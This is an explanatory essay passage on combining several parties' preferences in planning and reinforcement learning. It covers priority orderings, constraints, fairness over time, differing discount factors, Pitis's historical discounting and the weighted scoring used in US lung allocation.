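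This reply accounts for Diamond's example, but if a planner can add a new feature to the results whenever a preference breaks the rules, the rules exclude hardly anything. She therefore needs an independent reason to think that unfair treatment is bad for B, which is plausible for villagers but less so for, say, two companies bidding for the same radio frequency. The reply also doesn't justify choosing the halfway pump, which still totals only 8. Someone who favours that pump because it gives everyone something disagrees with Harsanyi about equality, and describing the coin toss more fully doesn't settle that disagreement.

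### Priorities and hard constraints

Planners sometimes want to rank objectives rather than trade one for another. A water authority might put drinking water first and consider irrigation only when two plans supply exactly the same amount of drinking water. This is a priority ordering, also called a lexicographic ordering because dictionaries sort words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match.

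A large weight on drinking water only approximates a strict ordering that puts drinking water first. With a weight of 1,000, an extra 2,000 units of irrigation would still outweigh one unit of drinking water. If differences in drinking water can be arbitrarily small, no fixed weight is always large enough. Under a strict ordering, however, irrigation would almost never count in practice, because it matters only when options tie exactly on drinking water, and exact ties are rare.

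A hard constraint avoids this by setting a minimum for one thing and maximising another. Suppose the district wants to do as well as possible for A, provided that B gets at least 4 on average. It ranks the halfway pump first, the pump in B second, and the pump in A, which breaks the constraint, last.

Constraints like this can reverse a preference when the same risk is added to both options. Suppose there is now a 50 per cent chance that the pump will go to B whatever the district decides. Choosing halfway then gives average returns of (2, 7), while choosing A gives (5, 5). Both satisfy the constraint, so the district now prefers A. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar example to show that constrained goals can violate independence, the axiom that mixing each of two options with a third in the same proportion shouldn't change which of the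 two is better.

They also show that constraints can violate continuity, the axiom that, for any three options ranked from best to worst, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle-ranked one. In the district's case, any gamble between the halfway pump and the pump in A gives B less than 4 on average. Even a one-in-a-million chance of the pump in A therefore makes the gamble worse than the pump in B, so no odds make the two equally good.

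A constraint on averages may also protect B less than the district intended. If the district can use a lottery, its best plan is to give the pump to A with a 60 per cent chance and to B otherwise, for average returns of 6 to A and 4 to B. B's average is high enough, but B gets nothing 60 per cent of the time. If the district requires B to get at least 4 in every case, it has to choose the halfway pump instead.

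### Can one reward express all this?

Skalse and Abate proved a version of Harsanyi's result for reinforcement learning. If a single Markovian reward ranks all policies the same way as some rule for combining several rewards, then a weighted sum of those rewards also gives that ranking. So except in trivial cases, no single Markovian reward can reproduce a priority ordering, a rule that maximizes the reward of the worst-off party, or a hard constraint.

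Skalse and Abate's requirement is demanding because the reward has to rank every policy correctly, including the bad ones. A designer who already knows she wants the pump halfway can simply reward the agent for putting it there. They reply that training on a complex problem rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones that training does find.

They also keep the description of the state fixed. If the agent's state includes each village's running total, the designer can give no reward during the season and then a reward equal to the product of the two totals at the end. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then maximise the expected welfare of returns. This method can't maximise the welfare of expected returns, because the final totals reflect only how the coin actually landed.

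Bowling and colleagues identify exactly which goals a single Markovian reward can represent. The preferences behind the goal must be complete and consistent, and they must satisfy independence, continuity and a further condition on how an earlier event changes the strength of later preferences. Their theorem doesn't show that all reasonable goals meet these conditions. Someone who wants a hard constraint can take the district's reversal as a reason to drop the constraint or to doubt independence.

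This question also came up in a dispute about how to build intelligent machines. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues proposed that abilities such as perception, language and social intelligence could all arise from maximising a single reward in a rich environment. They imagined an agent that gets a point for every round pebble it collects. To collect more, it might learn about tides, use tools and persuade people to help. They wrote that a single reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives", and treated multi-objective learning as a specialised problem whose solutions don't usually generalise.

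Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that the single reward is the special case, because it is a vector with only one entry. They pointed out that weighted sums miss some trade-offs, as with the halfway pump, and can't express priority orderings. They also thought the pebble collector was dangerous, and compared it to the thought experiment in which an AI system uses all the world's resources to make paperclips.

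The two sides were partly answering different questions. Silver and colleagues asked what could produce intelligence, and distinguished this from whether a reward can represent every goal. An agent could become highly intelligent while pursuing a goal that nobody should have given it. Vamplew and colleagues accepted that evolution, which optimises only for reproductive success, has produced animals with separate drives such as hunger and thirst, and that an agent with a single reward could conceivably develop similar drives.

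This argument is stronger as advice to designers. It is usually easier to specify safety, speed and cost separately than to find one number that captures all three, and after an accident, separate scores help people see what went wrong. But a vector of scores doesn't make an agent safe if it leaves out something the agent damages, and the agent still needs a rule for choosing between policies.

### Computing a set of policies

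Vamplew and colleagues propose that an agent should first work out the best policy for each way of weighing its objectives, then use the one that best fits what people currently want. People would review the results and, if their priorities changed, could switch to another policy without retraining the agent. The agent could also recognise an unfamiliar trade-off and either ask a person what to do or shut down safely. For example, it could do this if a parrot got loose in an automated factory and it had never had to weigh an animal's safety against production.

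Multi-objective reinforcement learning aims to do this. For small problems, methods related to Bellman's can find the front exactly, but for complex robots the challenge is to approximate it efficiently, according to *MO-Playground* (2026). A simple approach is to train one policy for each combination of weights. With weights in steps of 0.1, that takes 11 training runs for two parties, 66 for three and 1,001 for five. This approach would also never find the halfway pump, however fine the steps.

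*Population-Free Pareto Tracking for Sample-Efficient Multi-Policy MORL* (2025) calls an exhaustive search over weights impractical. It instead makes small changes to a policy that improve every objective at once, until no such change remains. *PA2D-MORL* (2026) looks for large gaps in the Pareto front found so far and fine-tunes the policies on either side of them.

Researchers often compare the resulting fronts by hypervolume. *MOCHA* (2026) defines this as the volume between the front and a reference point, which it sets at zero for every objective. With two parties, the hypervolume is an area. The three pump policies have a hypervolume of 16, which is the area of the 4-by-4 square under the halfway pump. The other two policies add nothing because their rectangles each have a side of length zero. Adding a policy that gives the villages (7, 2) would raise the hypervolume to 22. A larger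 hypervolume means the planner has better trade-offs to choose from, but it doesn't indicate which one to choose.

A developer who chooses a rule in advance can train a single policy instead. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for a chatbot in *GTALIGN*, treating the user and the model as two parties with welfare U and L. They trained the model to maximise √(UL), a form of the Nash product. Welfare levels of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same average as 0.5 and 0.5, but the first pair scores 0.3 and the second scores 0.5. Before answering, the model writes a table of how much each party would gain from different replies, such as a direct answer or a clarifying question.

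This reportedly raised the combined welfare score by 7.2 per cent on the four kinds of question used in training, and by 10.5 per cent on three other sets. In a test with people, user satisfaction rose by 11.3 per cent. The computing needs were modest by current standards. The model had 3 billion parameters and trained on about 8,100 questions, though a 32-billion-parameter model had to judge its answers. Writing the table also adds text to every reply.

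The satisfaction ratings are better evidence than the welfare score. Forty per cent of that score came from using the required format and filling in the table well, so the model could raise it without helping anyone. Answer quality also counted towards both U and L, which made their interests overlap. The results therefore show little about how the method would handle parties in real conflict, such as the two villages.

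### Fairness over time

If the district needs the pump every year, it can give the pump to A one year and B the next. Each village gets 10 over two years, compared with 8 if the pump is halfway both times. Tossing a coin each year also gives each village 10 on average, but half the time one village gets the pump in both years. Taking turns removes that risk, although the village that goes second may object if it is less patient.

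To have the parties take turns with the pump, the planner has to record who had it last. If the state records only that the dry season has begun, it is the same every year, so a policy based on it can't alternate between them. Alamdari and colleagues argue that fairness over time is generally non-Markovian because it depends on who has already received what.

Their model, the multi-stakeholder Markov decision process, gives each stakeholder a separate reward. A "status function" then uses the whole history to measure how well each one has done so far, and a welfare function combines these measures into a score. The planner also has to decide when to check. In one of their examples, a programme delivers 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries over four months. It can send 20,000 a month to country A for two months and then the same to B, or 10,000 a month to each throughout. These are the doses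 that the country with fewer has received by the end of each month:

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 0 | 0 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Both every month | 10,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 |

A check at the end finds no difference between the countries, while monthly checks show that B went without for two months. Alamdari and colleagues distinguish fairness measured at the end, at regular intervals, at every step, and at chosen points, such as after every million doses. A monthly score can still omit which country was behind. If A goes short in January and B in February, a planner may want the two shortages to cancel out, which requires a record of each country's position.

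Adding a memory to the state makes the problem Markovian again, so standard methods can solve it. Alamdari and colleagues proved that a finite memory is enough only if the stakeholders' status can take a limited number of values and a machine with a fixed number of internal states can work out the current one. A count that can grow without limit doesn't meet these conditions, but in practice most tasks end before it gets too large to store.

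A larger memory also means more situations to learn about, so FairQCM learns from imaginary histories as well as real ones. Suppose a server gives Ann a doughnut when she has had three and Ben has had one. Who comes to the counter next doesn't depend on those numbers, so the program can also calculate what the reward would have been if Ann had already had four and Ben two.

They tested this in a simulated shop with five customers, each at the counter 80 per cent of the time. The shop baked 100 doughnuts, one per step, and any doughnut given to an absent customer went to waste. The reward was based on the Nash product of the customers' totals, with 1 added to each total so that a customer with no doughnuts didn't reduce the product to zero. FairQCM achieved higher welfare over ten runs than programs with other kinds of memory, including a neural network that learned what to remember. However,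 the neural network learned more quickly not to waste doughnuts.

Some of FairQCM's advantage may come from extra computation. It learned from 2,048 experiences at a time, compared with 256 for the neural network and 64 for the programs with simpler memories. Even so, all the experiments together took less than 24 hours on one quad-core computer.

In a second simulation, a bank lent to two groups of two people. Members of one group began with a 50 per cent chance of repaying a loan, and members of the other with 90 per cent. Each repayment raised a borrower's chance by 10 percentage points and each default lowered it by 10, within limits of 20 and 90 per cent. The bank had to make a profit of at least 10 per cent while keeping the number of loans to each group as equal as possible over 40 steps. All the programs met the profit target, and FairQCM kept the number of loans most nearly equal.

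However, giving both groups the same number of loans may not be good for the borrowers. Someone whose chance of repaying has fallen to 40 per cent will probably default on the next loan, and a default would lower that chance again. The program's memory records how many more loans one group has received than the other, but its fairness score doesn't reflect whether the loans helped. A better memory can't correct that, because the problem is what the designer chose to count as a benefit.

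## Can one agent serve people who differ in patience?

Stakeholders can want the same things and still disagree about when to have them. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hotel that Alice and Bob own together. It earns each of them $3 million a year. If they expand it, each pays $1 million that year instead of earning anything, then earns $6 million every year after that. Alice's yearly discount factor γ is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3, so Alice wants to expand at once and Bob never wants to.

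Suppose an agent runs the hotel for both of them and adds up their discounted earnings. These are the results in millions of dollars:

| When they expand | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 11.0 | 2.0 | 13.0 |
| After 1 year | 10.3 | 3.7 | 14.0 |
| After 2 years | 9.9 | 4.2 | 14.1 |
| After 3 years | 9.6 | 4.4 | 14.0 |
| Never | 9.0 | 4.5 | 13.5 |

Expanding at once leaves Alice 2 better off and Bob 2.5 worse off than never expanding. Each year of delay cuts her gain by a third and his loss by two-thirds. The total is highest after a two-year delay, when her gain is 0.89 and his loss is 0.28. Any further delay reduces her gain by more than it reduces his loss.

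### Why the agent has to count the years

When everyone has the same discount factor, there is always a best plan that depends only on the current state. That isn't true here. The unexpanded hotel is in the same state every year, so an agent without a memory must expand either at once or never, and the better of these totals 13.5. Leaving the decision to chance helps a little. If the agent has a 25 per cent chance of expanding each year, the expected total is 13.67, and no other fixed chance raises it above 13.68. (Bahmani and colleagues give 25 per cent as the chance of not expanding, but their total matches a 25 per cent chance of expanding.)

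Memoryless plans are simple to carry out but can be very hard to find. Bahmani and colleagues proved that deciding whether any memoryless plan reaches a given total is NP-hard, even for two people who receive identical rewards. This means no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

The proof uses a decision problem with many switches. An agent that reaches a switch after two steps should set it one way, but after three steps it should set it the other way, because the impatient person's loss has shrunk faster than the patient person's gain. An agent that counts its steps can choose the setting when it arrives, but a memoryless agent must use the same setting every time. Finding settings that work for every route is as hard as a well-known logic problem: choosing which of many statements to make true and which to make false so that a long list of conditions all hold.

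Counting plans are easier to find because the most patient person's interests eventually outweigh everyone else's. The algorithm starts with the plan that is best for the most patient person, using the next most patient to break ties. It then works out when departing from that plan would raise the total. Alice's best plan is to expand now, so each year the agent compares what she would lose by waiting another year with what Bob would gain:

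| Years waited so far | Alice's loss | Bob's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Waiting is worthwhile only the first two times. In larger problems, the agent finds the step after which no departure can help, then uses Bellman's method to work backwards from that step.

This is efficient unless two people's discount factors are very close but not equal. In one example, the agent must plan 762 steps ahead when the factors are about 0.526 and 0.524, and 120,324 steps ahead when they are about 0.50251 and 0.50249. Such cases should be rare in practice, since nobody can measure patience that precisely and a planner would normally round the figures.

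### How a group becomes present-biased

Alice and Bob may not keep to the plan of expanding after two years. Suppose they review it after one year, and the agent again gives equal weight to what each of them wants from that day on. The hotel and their discount factors haven't changed, so the best plan is to wait two more years. If they review it every year, they never expand, and the total is 13.5 instead of 14.1.

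Foreseeing this doesn't help them. In any year, expanding at once is worth 13, while waiting is worth at least 13.5 whatever they do later. They would need a commitment device, such as a builder's contract that is expensive to cancel.

Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, show that this problem is very general. In their example, a couple, Constantine and Patience, have daily discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8. They can have 10 units of welfare each today or 15 each tomorrow. The discounted totals are 20 and 19.5, so they take the 10. If both options are a day later, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so they plan to wait for the 15. The couple is present-biased when they choose by total welfare, even though Constantine always prefers the 10 and Patience always prefers the 15.

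The bias arises because Constantine's weights shrink faster than Patience's, so the further ahead the couple look, the more their joint choice depends on what Patience wants. If a large group has discount factors spread evenly between 0 and 1, the discounting of its total welfare follows the hyperbolic curve exactly. The same kind of averaging makes Weitzman's discount rate decline.

Jackson and Yariv looked for a way to combine preferences, other than adding up welfare, that avoids the reversal. They proved that if people differ in patience, any rule that is time-consistent and respects unanimous preferences must be dictatorial, meaning that it follows one person's preferences and ignores everyone else's.

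Their proof uses an earlier result by the economist Tjalling Koopmans, which implies that a consistent group must have a single discount factor. Suppose one member cares only about today (γ = 0), another cares equally about every day (γ = 1), and the group compromises on 0.5. These are the values of three plans at each discount factor:

| Plan | Welfare on days 1, 2 and 3 | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 |
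|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| B | 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| C | 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

Both members prefer B to A, but the group prefers A. Jackson and Yariv show that a similar pair of plans exists whenever the group's discount factor differs from every member's.

Voting doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a third member has a discount factor γ of 0.5. One majority then prefers B to A, another prefers C to B, and a third prefers A to C, so no option beats both of the others. Jackson and Yariv (2012), in slides with the same title as their paper, report that groups of three voting in a laboratory produced such cycles 80 to 100 per cent as often as selfish voting would predict.

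### Sixty planners in a laboratory

Jackson and Yariv also asked 60 people in Los Angeles to act as planners and make 38 choices on behalf of others. In one pair of choices, the discount factor was 0.2 for one recipient and 0.9 for the other. The planner could give each recipient 105 tokens at once or 160 tokens one period later. The first option was worth 105 to each recipient, or 210 in total. The second was worth 32 to one and 144 to the other, or 176 in total. When both options were delayed by one more period, the totals were 116 and 136, so a planner who maximised the total would switch to the 160 tokens.

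Three-quarters of the planners were present-biased, and only one of the 60 was consistent throughout. About a third chose as if they cared only about the total, while the others also seemed to dislike inequality. The published article, *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (2014), reports the same main results.

Nobody waited between the "periods" in the experiment. Tokens for later periods were worth less money, and the main sessions showed planners only the final value to each recipient. Other sessions that showed the tokens and discount factors produced similar choices. This design kept the planners' own impatience from affecting the results, but it meant that nobody reconsidered a plan after time had passed. Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, argue that the experiment therefore didn't test time consistency. In a proper test, a planner would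 choose a plan, recipients would get their first-period rewards, and the planner would then say whether they still wanted the rest of the plan. The results do show that people who add up other people's welfare make the choices the theory predicts.

### Work and play

The same conflict can occur within one person who has several motives, or in an AI agent with several objectives. In Pitis (2023), *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, an agent chooses each day between work and play. Play earns 0.5 and has a discount factor γ of 0.5. Work earns 0.3 and has a discount factor γ of 0.9. The agent adds up the two discounted totals:

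| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But tomorrow the agent faces the same four values, so it plays again. It ends up always playing, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that no agent can satisfy all of these requirements if its parties may differ in patience:

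- The premises of Harsanyi's theorem hold: the agent and each party go by expected utility, and the agent is indifferent whenever all the parties are.
- The agent and each party are time-consistent.
- The rule works for any combination of preferences, and every party's preferences make a difference.

The proof calculates the same quantity in two ways. Take two plans that begin with the same action, and let D₁ and D₂ be how much better the first plan is for each party from the next step onwards. By Harsanyi's theorem, the agent values this difference at w₁D₁ + w₂D₂. To find its value today, the agent can multiply that sum by its own discount factor, γ_A. It can also discount each party's difference by that party's factor and then add them. The answers have to match:

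$$\gamma_A\,(w_1 D_1 + w_2 D_2) = w_1\gamma_1 D_1 + w_2\gamma_2 D_2$$

If the first party is indifferent between two plans, D₁ is 0 and the equation holds only if γ_A equals γ₂. If the second party is indifferent instead, the equation holds only if γ_A equals γ₁. All three discount factors must therefore be the same, which contradicts the requirement that the rule work for any combination of preferences.

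### Letting the weights change

The equation uses the same weights today and at the next step. Pitis removes the contradiction by letting them change. After each step, the agent multiplies each party's weight by that party's own discount factor:

$$w_i(\text{next}) \propto w_i\,\gamma_i$$

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", and only the ratio between the weights matters. After a day of play, the weight on play falls from 1 to 0.5 and the weight on work falls from 1 to 0.9. Always working is then worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70. Playing once more before working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned.

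The agent's reward is no longer Markovian, but remembering one extra number for each party is enough. If the discount factors are constant, that number depends only on how much time has passed. In the hotel example, Alice's weight is twice Bob's after one year, and the agent still prefers to wait. After two years, her weight is four times his, and the agent expands.

Under this repair, the parties' preferences in the first period control every later period. After ten years, Alice's weight is 1,024 times Bob's. In year one, Bob might accept this because he cares very little about year ten. But when year ten arrives, he cares about it as much as he once cared about year one, and he has almost no say. The problem is worse if people's preferences change or new people take over, because the agent still follows a plan based on what the original parties wanted.

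An agent could instead treat the preferences at each future step as those of a separate party. Pitis points out that if welfare has an upper limit and there are infinitely many steps, a finite number of early steps still determine the outcome. Another option is to require the agent to follow the best fixed plan, which in the example is always to work. But playing on the first day would make the present decision-maker better off (3.20 instead of 3.00) without making any later one worse off.

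### Historical discounting

Pitis proposes a compromise called historical discounting, in which the agent gradually gives less weight to its original preferences. At each step, it mixes the weights it has carried forward with the weights its parties would have if it started again today:

$$y_i(\text{next}) = m\,\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_A}\,y_i + (1-m)\,w_i(\text{today})$$

Here y_i is party *i*'s adjusted weight, and m is a number between 0 and 1 (Pitis writes it as η). The agent follows the original plan forever if m = 1 and starts again at every step if m = 0.

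In a numerical example, the person's tastes change over the first ten steps. At first they enjoy play at any time, but later they value it only as an occasional treat. These are some of the results, with each plan valued by the preferences of the first step:

| m | What the agent does | Value at the first step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Plays for 3 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.932 |
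| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.198 |
| 1 | Plays once, then always works | 3.200 |

At m = 0.9, the original decision-maker loses only 3 per cent of the possible value, and the person's later wish for an occasional treat takes effect after 15 steps. The loss is small because the original decision-maker discounts the distant future heavily. A more patient decision-maker would lose more by giving up control at the same point.

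The formula also needs a value for γ_A, the agent's own discount factor, which Pitis's theorem doesn't specify. In the full repair, changing γ_A rescales all the weights equally, so it doesn't affect which plan is best from a given point. But γ_A does affect the relative weights under historical discounting, which adds old weights to new ones. When m is 0.9 and the starting weights on work and play stay at 1, work has five times the weight of play in the long run if γ_A is 0.9, but only 2.9 times if γ_A is 1. Pitis suggests several ways to set γ_A, such as using the most patient party's discount factor, but regards the choice as an ethical one and doesn't settle it.

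### When the parties disagree about the facts

People who share an agent may also have different beliefs about what will happen. Andrew Critch (2017), and then Nishant Desai, Critch and Stuart Russell (2018), studied this problem under the name "negotiable reinforcement learning". They showed that to be Pareto efficient by the parties' own beliefs, an agent has to change how much weight it gives each party as that party's predictions succeed or fail.

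Suppose two farmers, Carla and Dev, share a harvesting robot. Carla thinks the chance of a dry summer is 80 per cent, and Dev thinks it is 20 per cent. Having the robot for the whole autumn is worth 1 to either of them, and sharing it is worth 0.6 to each. They could agree that Carla gets it if the summer is dry and Dev gets it otherwise. Each then expects a value of 0.8, so both prefer this to sharing.

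An agent arrives at the same arrangement if it multiplies each party's weight by the probability which that party gave to what actually happened:

$$w_i(\text{next}) \propto w_i\,P_i(\text{what happened})$$

If the farmers start with equal weights and the summer is dry, Carla's weight becomes four times Dev's, and the agent gives her the robot. This rule closely resembles Pitis's repair, but uses probabilities instead of discount factors. In both cases, the agent carries out a plan that was efficient according to the parties' original views, and one party gradually loses influence as a result.

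Desai, Critch and Russell also noted that Harsanyi's theorem fails when the parties have different beliefs. Pitis replies that Desai, Critch and Russell's method can produce a poor outcome for the group if the agent is better informed than the people it serves. For example, the farmers' expected shares under the bet add up to 1 whatever the true chance of a dry summer, while sharing the robot gives a total of 1.2. Both accept the bet only because at least one of them is wrong about the weather. An agent with a good forecast could show it to them before they agreed to anything. If they still disagreed, it would have to choose between respecting their beliefs and doing what it expected to be best for them.

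### Which requirement to give up

Some of the requirements aren't worth giving up. Dropping expected utility wouldn't help much, because Jackson and Yariv reached a similar conclusion without using gambles. An agent that ignored unanimous preferences, or followed only one person's, wouldn't be serving the group.

A planner could remove the conflict by imposing one discount factor on everyone. Pitis raises the possibility that there is an "objective" time preference but doesn't argue for one. Imposing a shared discount factor might be reasonable if someone's impatience were a mistake they would later regret. It is harder to justify if they want money soon because they are in debt.

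People can sometimes avoid the conflict by trading. Suppose Alice and Bob expand the hotel at once, and she pays him $4 million today for his profits from the third year onwards. Those profits are worth 8 to her and 1 to him. She ends up with 15 and he with 5, which is more than either gets from any plan in the first table. This works only if Alice can find the money and Bob can sell his share. Two people who disagree about how quickly to cut carbon emissions can't divide the climate this way.

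Where trade is impossible, Millner and Heal offer a useful way to see what is left. They distinguish three properties that are easy to confuse:

- Stationarity: delaying two options equally doesn't change which one the group prefers today.
- Time invariance: the group judges its future by the same standard whatever the date.
- Time consistency: the group still wants to carry out its plan when the time comes.

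Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. A group that respects its members' differing patience can't have stationarity, so it can't have both time invariance and time consistency. Jackson and Yariv found time consistency impossible for such a group because their definition combines stationarity with time invariance. A group that gives up time invariance can remain time-consistent by changing its members' weights over time. Millner and Heal derived a rule for changing the weights, and Pitis later derived the same rule.

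Millner and Heal use an example of twins to argue for keeping time consistency within a fixed group. Ada and Bertha inherit a fortune at 60, and a planner gives each of them half. Ten years later, impatient Ada has spent most of hers and patient Bertha has saved. A time-invariant planner would ignore the past and divide what remains equally again, taking some of Bertha's savings to fund Ada's spending. Most people would consider that unfair. Millner and Heal also cite a study of household spending by Adams and colleagues, which found strong evidence against a single shared discount factor and considerable support for weights that change over time.

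The case is different when the people change. In Millner and Heal's other example, a country discovers oil, and each generation decides how much to extract. Millner and Heal expect each generation to apply its own mixture of patience and impatience, which makes time invariance a plausible description of what would happen, but they don't claim that it would be right. Pitis argues on moral grounds that the present generation shouldn't have to carry out its ancestors' preferences.

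For an agent that serves the same people throughout, the best requirement to give up is therefore that it always make the same choice in the same state. It should record how the weights have changed and keep to the plan its users agreed to. If its users change, historical discounting is more defensible, because it gives newcomers a say without overturning the plan every day. Either way, the record becomes valuable. If a software update erased it in the hotel's tenth year and reset the weights, Bob's share of the total weight would jump from about 0.1 per cent to half.

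## Who decides how much each party counts?

The agent that runs Alice and Bob's hotel can update their weights by a rule, but somebody has to choose the starting weights. A public body can publish them as percentages. A developer can train a model on people's comparisons, which gives each person some influence without anyone writing down how much. A company can write principles for whose instructions and interests come first.

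### Points for a pair of lungs

The United States has used published weights to allocate donated lungs since March 2023. When lungs become available, a computer ranks the medically eligible patients, and the top patient gets the first offer. Before then, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules, first sorted patients into groups, such as those with the donor's blood type within 250 nautical miles. Medical scores affected the order only within each group, so a very sick patient who lived just outside that radius could rank below a healthier one inside it.

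Every patient now gets a single score out of 100. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) lists the earlier weights and the ones that replaced them on 7 May 2026:

| What earns points | Before | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of dying within a year without a transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| Expected survival in the five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| Being hard to match (blood type, antibodies, height) | 15 | 14.2 |
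| Being under 18 | 20 | 18.9 |
| Having donated an organ | 5 | 4.7 |
| Being close to the donor's hospital | 10 | 15 |

The computer rates the patient on each item from 0 to 100 per cent, multiplies each rating by its weight and adds up the results. OPTN's *Guide to calculating lung composite allocation score* gives the formula for urgency as

$$\frac{25^{\,1-d/365}-1}{24}$$

where d is the number of days in the next year that the patient can expect to live without a transplant. The rating is 3 per cent at 300 days, 14 per cent at 200 and 39 per cent at 100, so each lost day matters more as time runs out. The survival rating is a straight line: the days of life a patient can expect in the five years after a transplant, divided by 1,826.

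The old medical score counted only the first year after a transplant. Suppose one patient has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each year and another has an 80 per cent chance. Their survival ratings would be about 95 and 90 per cent over one year, and about 78 and 60 per cent over five. If survival has a weight of 25, the first patient's lead grows from 1.3 points to 4.4. Lengthening the horizon therefore more than triples the influence of survival on this choice, even if the weight stays the same.

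### Asking people for the weights

OPTN asked the transplant community how much each item should count. Alcorn (2020), in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, reports that 196 people took part, of whom 44 per cent worked at transplant hospitals and 31 per cent were patients. For each pair of items, they said which should matter more and how much more, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). Participants took eight minutes on average, and a computer turned their answers into percentages.

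Hospital staff would have dominated a plain average, so Alcorn also calculated one that counted six groups equally. In that average, being under 18 got 22 per cent of the weight, survival after a transplant 19, urgency 18, being hard to match 18, having donated an organ 11 and distance 10. OPTN's lung committee did the same exercise and put urgency first, at 27 per cent. The final weights match neither set of answers. The committee also considered how different weights would affect patients, and Valapour simulated several combinations of weights for urgency, survival and distance.

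The exercise asked about survival in the first year after a transplant, but the policy adopted five-year survival. Some participants commented that one year was too short or that they would have answered differently about longer-term results. Every group wanted survival to count for more, relative to urgency, than it did in the old medical score. These responses suggest support for a longer view, but they don't show how much weight people would have given five-year survival.

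Percentage weights can also mislead people who don't know what range of values they cover. An analysis of past decisions found that the old system gave distance 81 per cent of the weight. That figure came from comparing a patient at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away. Over more realistic ranges, distance still mattered most, but its share was far lower.

### Type O patients and the first results

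The new system soon put patients with type O blood at a disadvantage. As in kidney exchange, they have to compete with everyone else for type O donors. OPTN (2023) explains that the old system generally put patients with the donor's exact blood type ahead of those who were only compatible, which kept many type O lungs for type O patients. The new score dropped that priority and relied on points for being hard to match. Lyden, Valapour and colleagues report in *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type* that the simulation behind the policy contained an error.

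OPTN changed the points in September 2023, about six months after the launch. Type O patients now got 5 points, type B 2.24, type A 0.30 and type AB none, according to UNOS's *Implementation notice* (2023). The corrected scale gives the full 5 points to the blood type that is hardest to match. Without that adjustment, the same curve would give type O patients only about 0.8 points, because half of all donors are compatible with them. In the first three months after the change, transplants for type O patients rose by 11.6 per cent, and deaths on the waiting list didn't rise noticeably for any blood type, according to OPTN's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase After Modified Blood Type Rating*.

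*Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026) reviews early studies that found more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list under the new score. RT Magazine reports that the most urgent 5 per cent of patients were three times less likely to die waiting than under the system used before 2017. That comparison leaves out the system used immediately before the score, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the score.

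Along with these gains, the median distance between donor and transplant hospitals rose from 193 nautical miles to 379, and then to 417 after the type O correction. The OPTN proposal had instead predicted that fewer lungs would need to travel by air.

### A change to the weights

In October 2025, the federal agency that oversees OPTN reported that more organs were going to patients out of order, and that the rise had coincided with the new lung policy. In November, OPTN's board decided to make lung allocation simpler by favouring nearby patients. It raised the weight on distance from 10 to 15 and reduced the other weights in proportion. It also replaced the two scales for distance with a single, steeper one.

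The new scale can matter more than the new weight. Suppose two patients are alike except in these respects:

| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected days of life in the next year without a transplant | 100 | 300 |
| Expected days of life in the five years after one | 1,300 | 1,600 |
| Distance from the donor | 1,000 nautical miles | 50 nautical miles |
| Score under the earlier rules | 34.7 | 32.5 |
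| Score if only the weights had changed | 36.8 | 36.2 |
| Score since May 2026 | 29.8 | 36.1 |

The sicker patient would still have come first if the board had changed only the weights. The steeper scale reverses the order, because it widens the nearby patient's advantage on distance from 2.7 points to 11. Someone told only that the weight on distance rose from 10 to 15 per cent would underestimate the change.

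The decision also went against the 2020 exercise, in which people had ranked distance last. Lung Transplant Foundation's *An Urgent Advocacy Update on Lung Allocation Changes* says the lung committee unanimously opposed the change, fearing more deaths among the most urgent patients. The board used an emergency procedure, so public comment came after the decision. In the comments on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, transplant directors from California and Washington said the change would reduce their patients' access to lungs. A study covered by RT Magazine had found that fewer donors were effectively available to patients in the western United States than in parts of the Midwest and South.

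One commenter opposed the change at first, then partly changed his mind. He argued that giving distance more weight might reduce hospitals' incentive to put patients forward only when they were extremely ill, which could save more years of life in the long run. He also suggested counting three or four years of survival instead of five, to help older patients. Nobody can tell yet whether he is right about the incentives. But because OPTN publishes its formulas, he and the transplant directors could argue about specific numbers, and outsiders can work out which patients gain or lose.

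### Reward learning as an election

Developers who train a chatbot on people's comparisons also combine conflicting preferences, but they don't usually publish how much weight each person gets. The reward model described earlier uses one score per response to explain everyone's choices. If people disagree because they want different things, training treats the disagreement as noise around a shared opinion.

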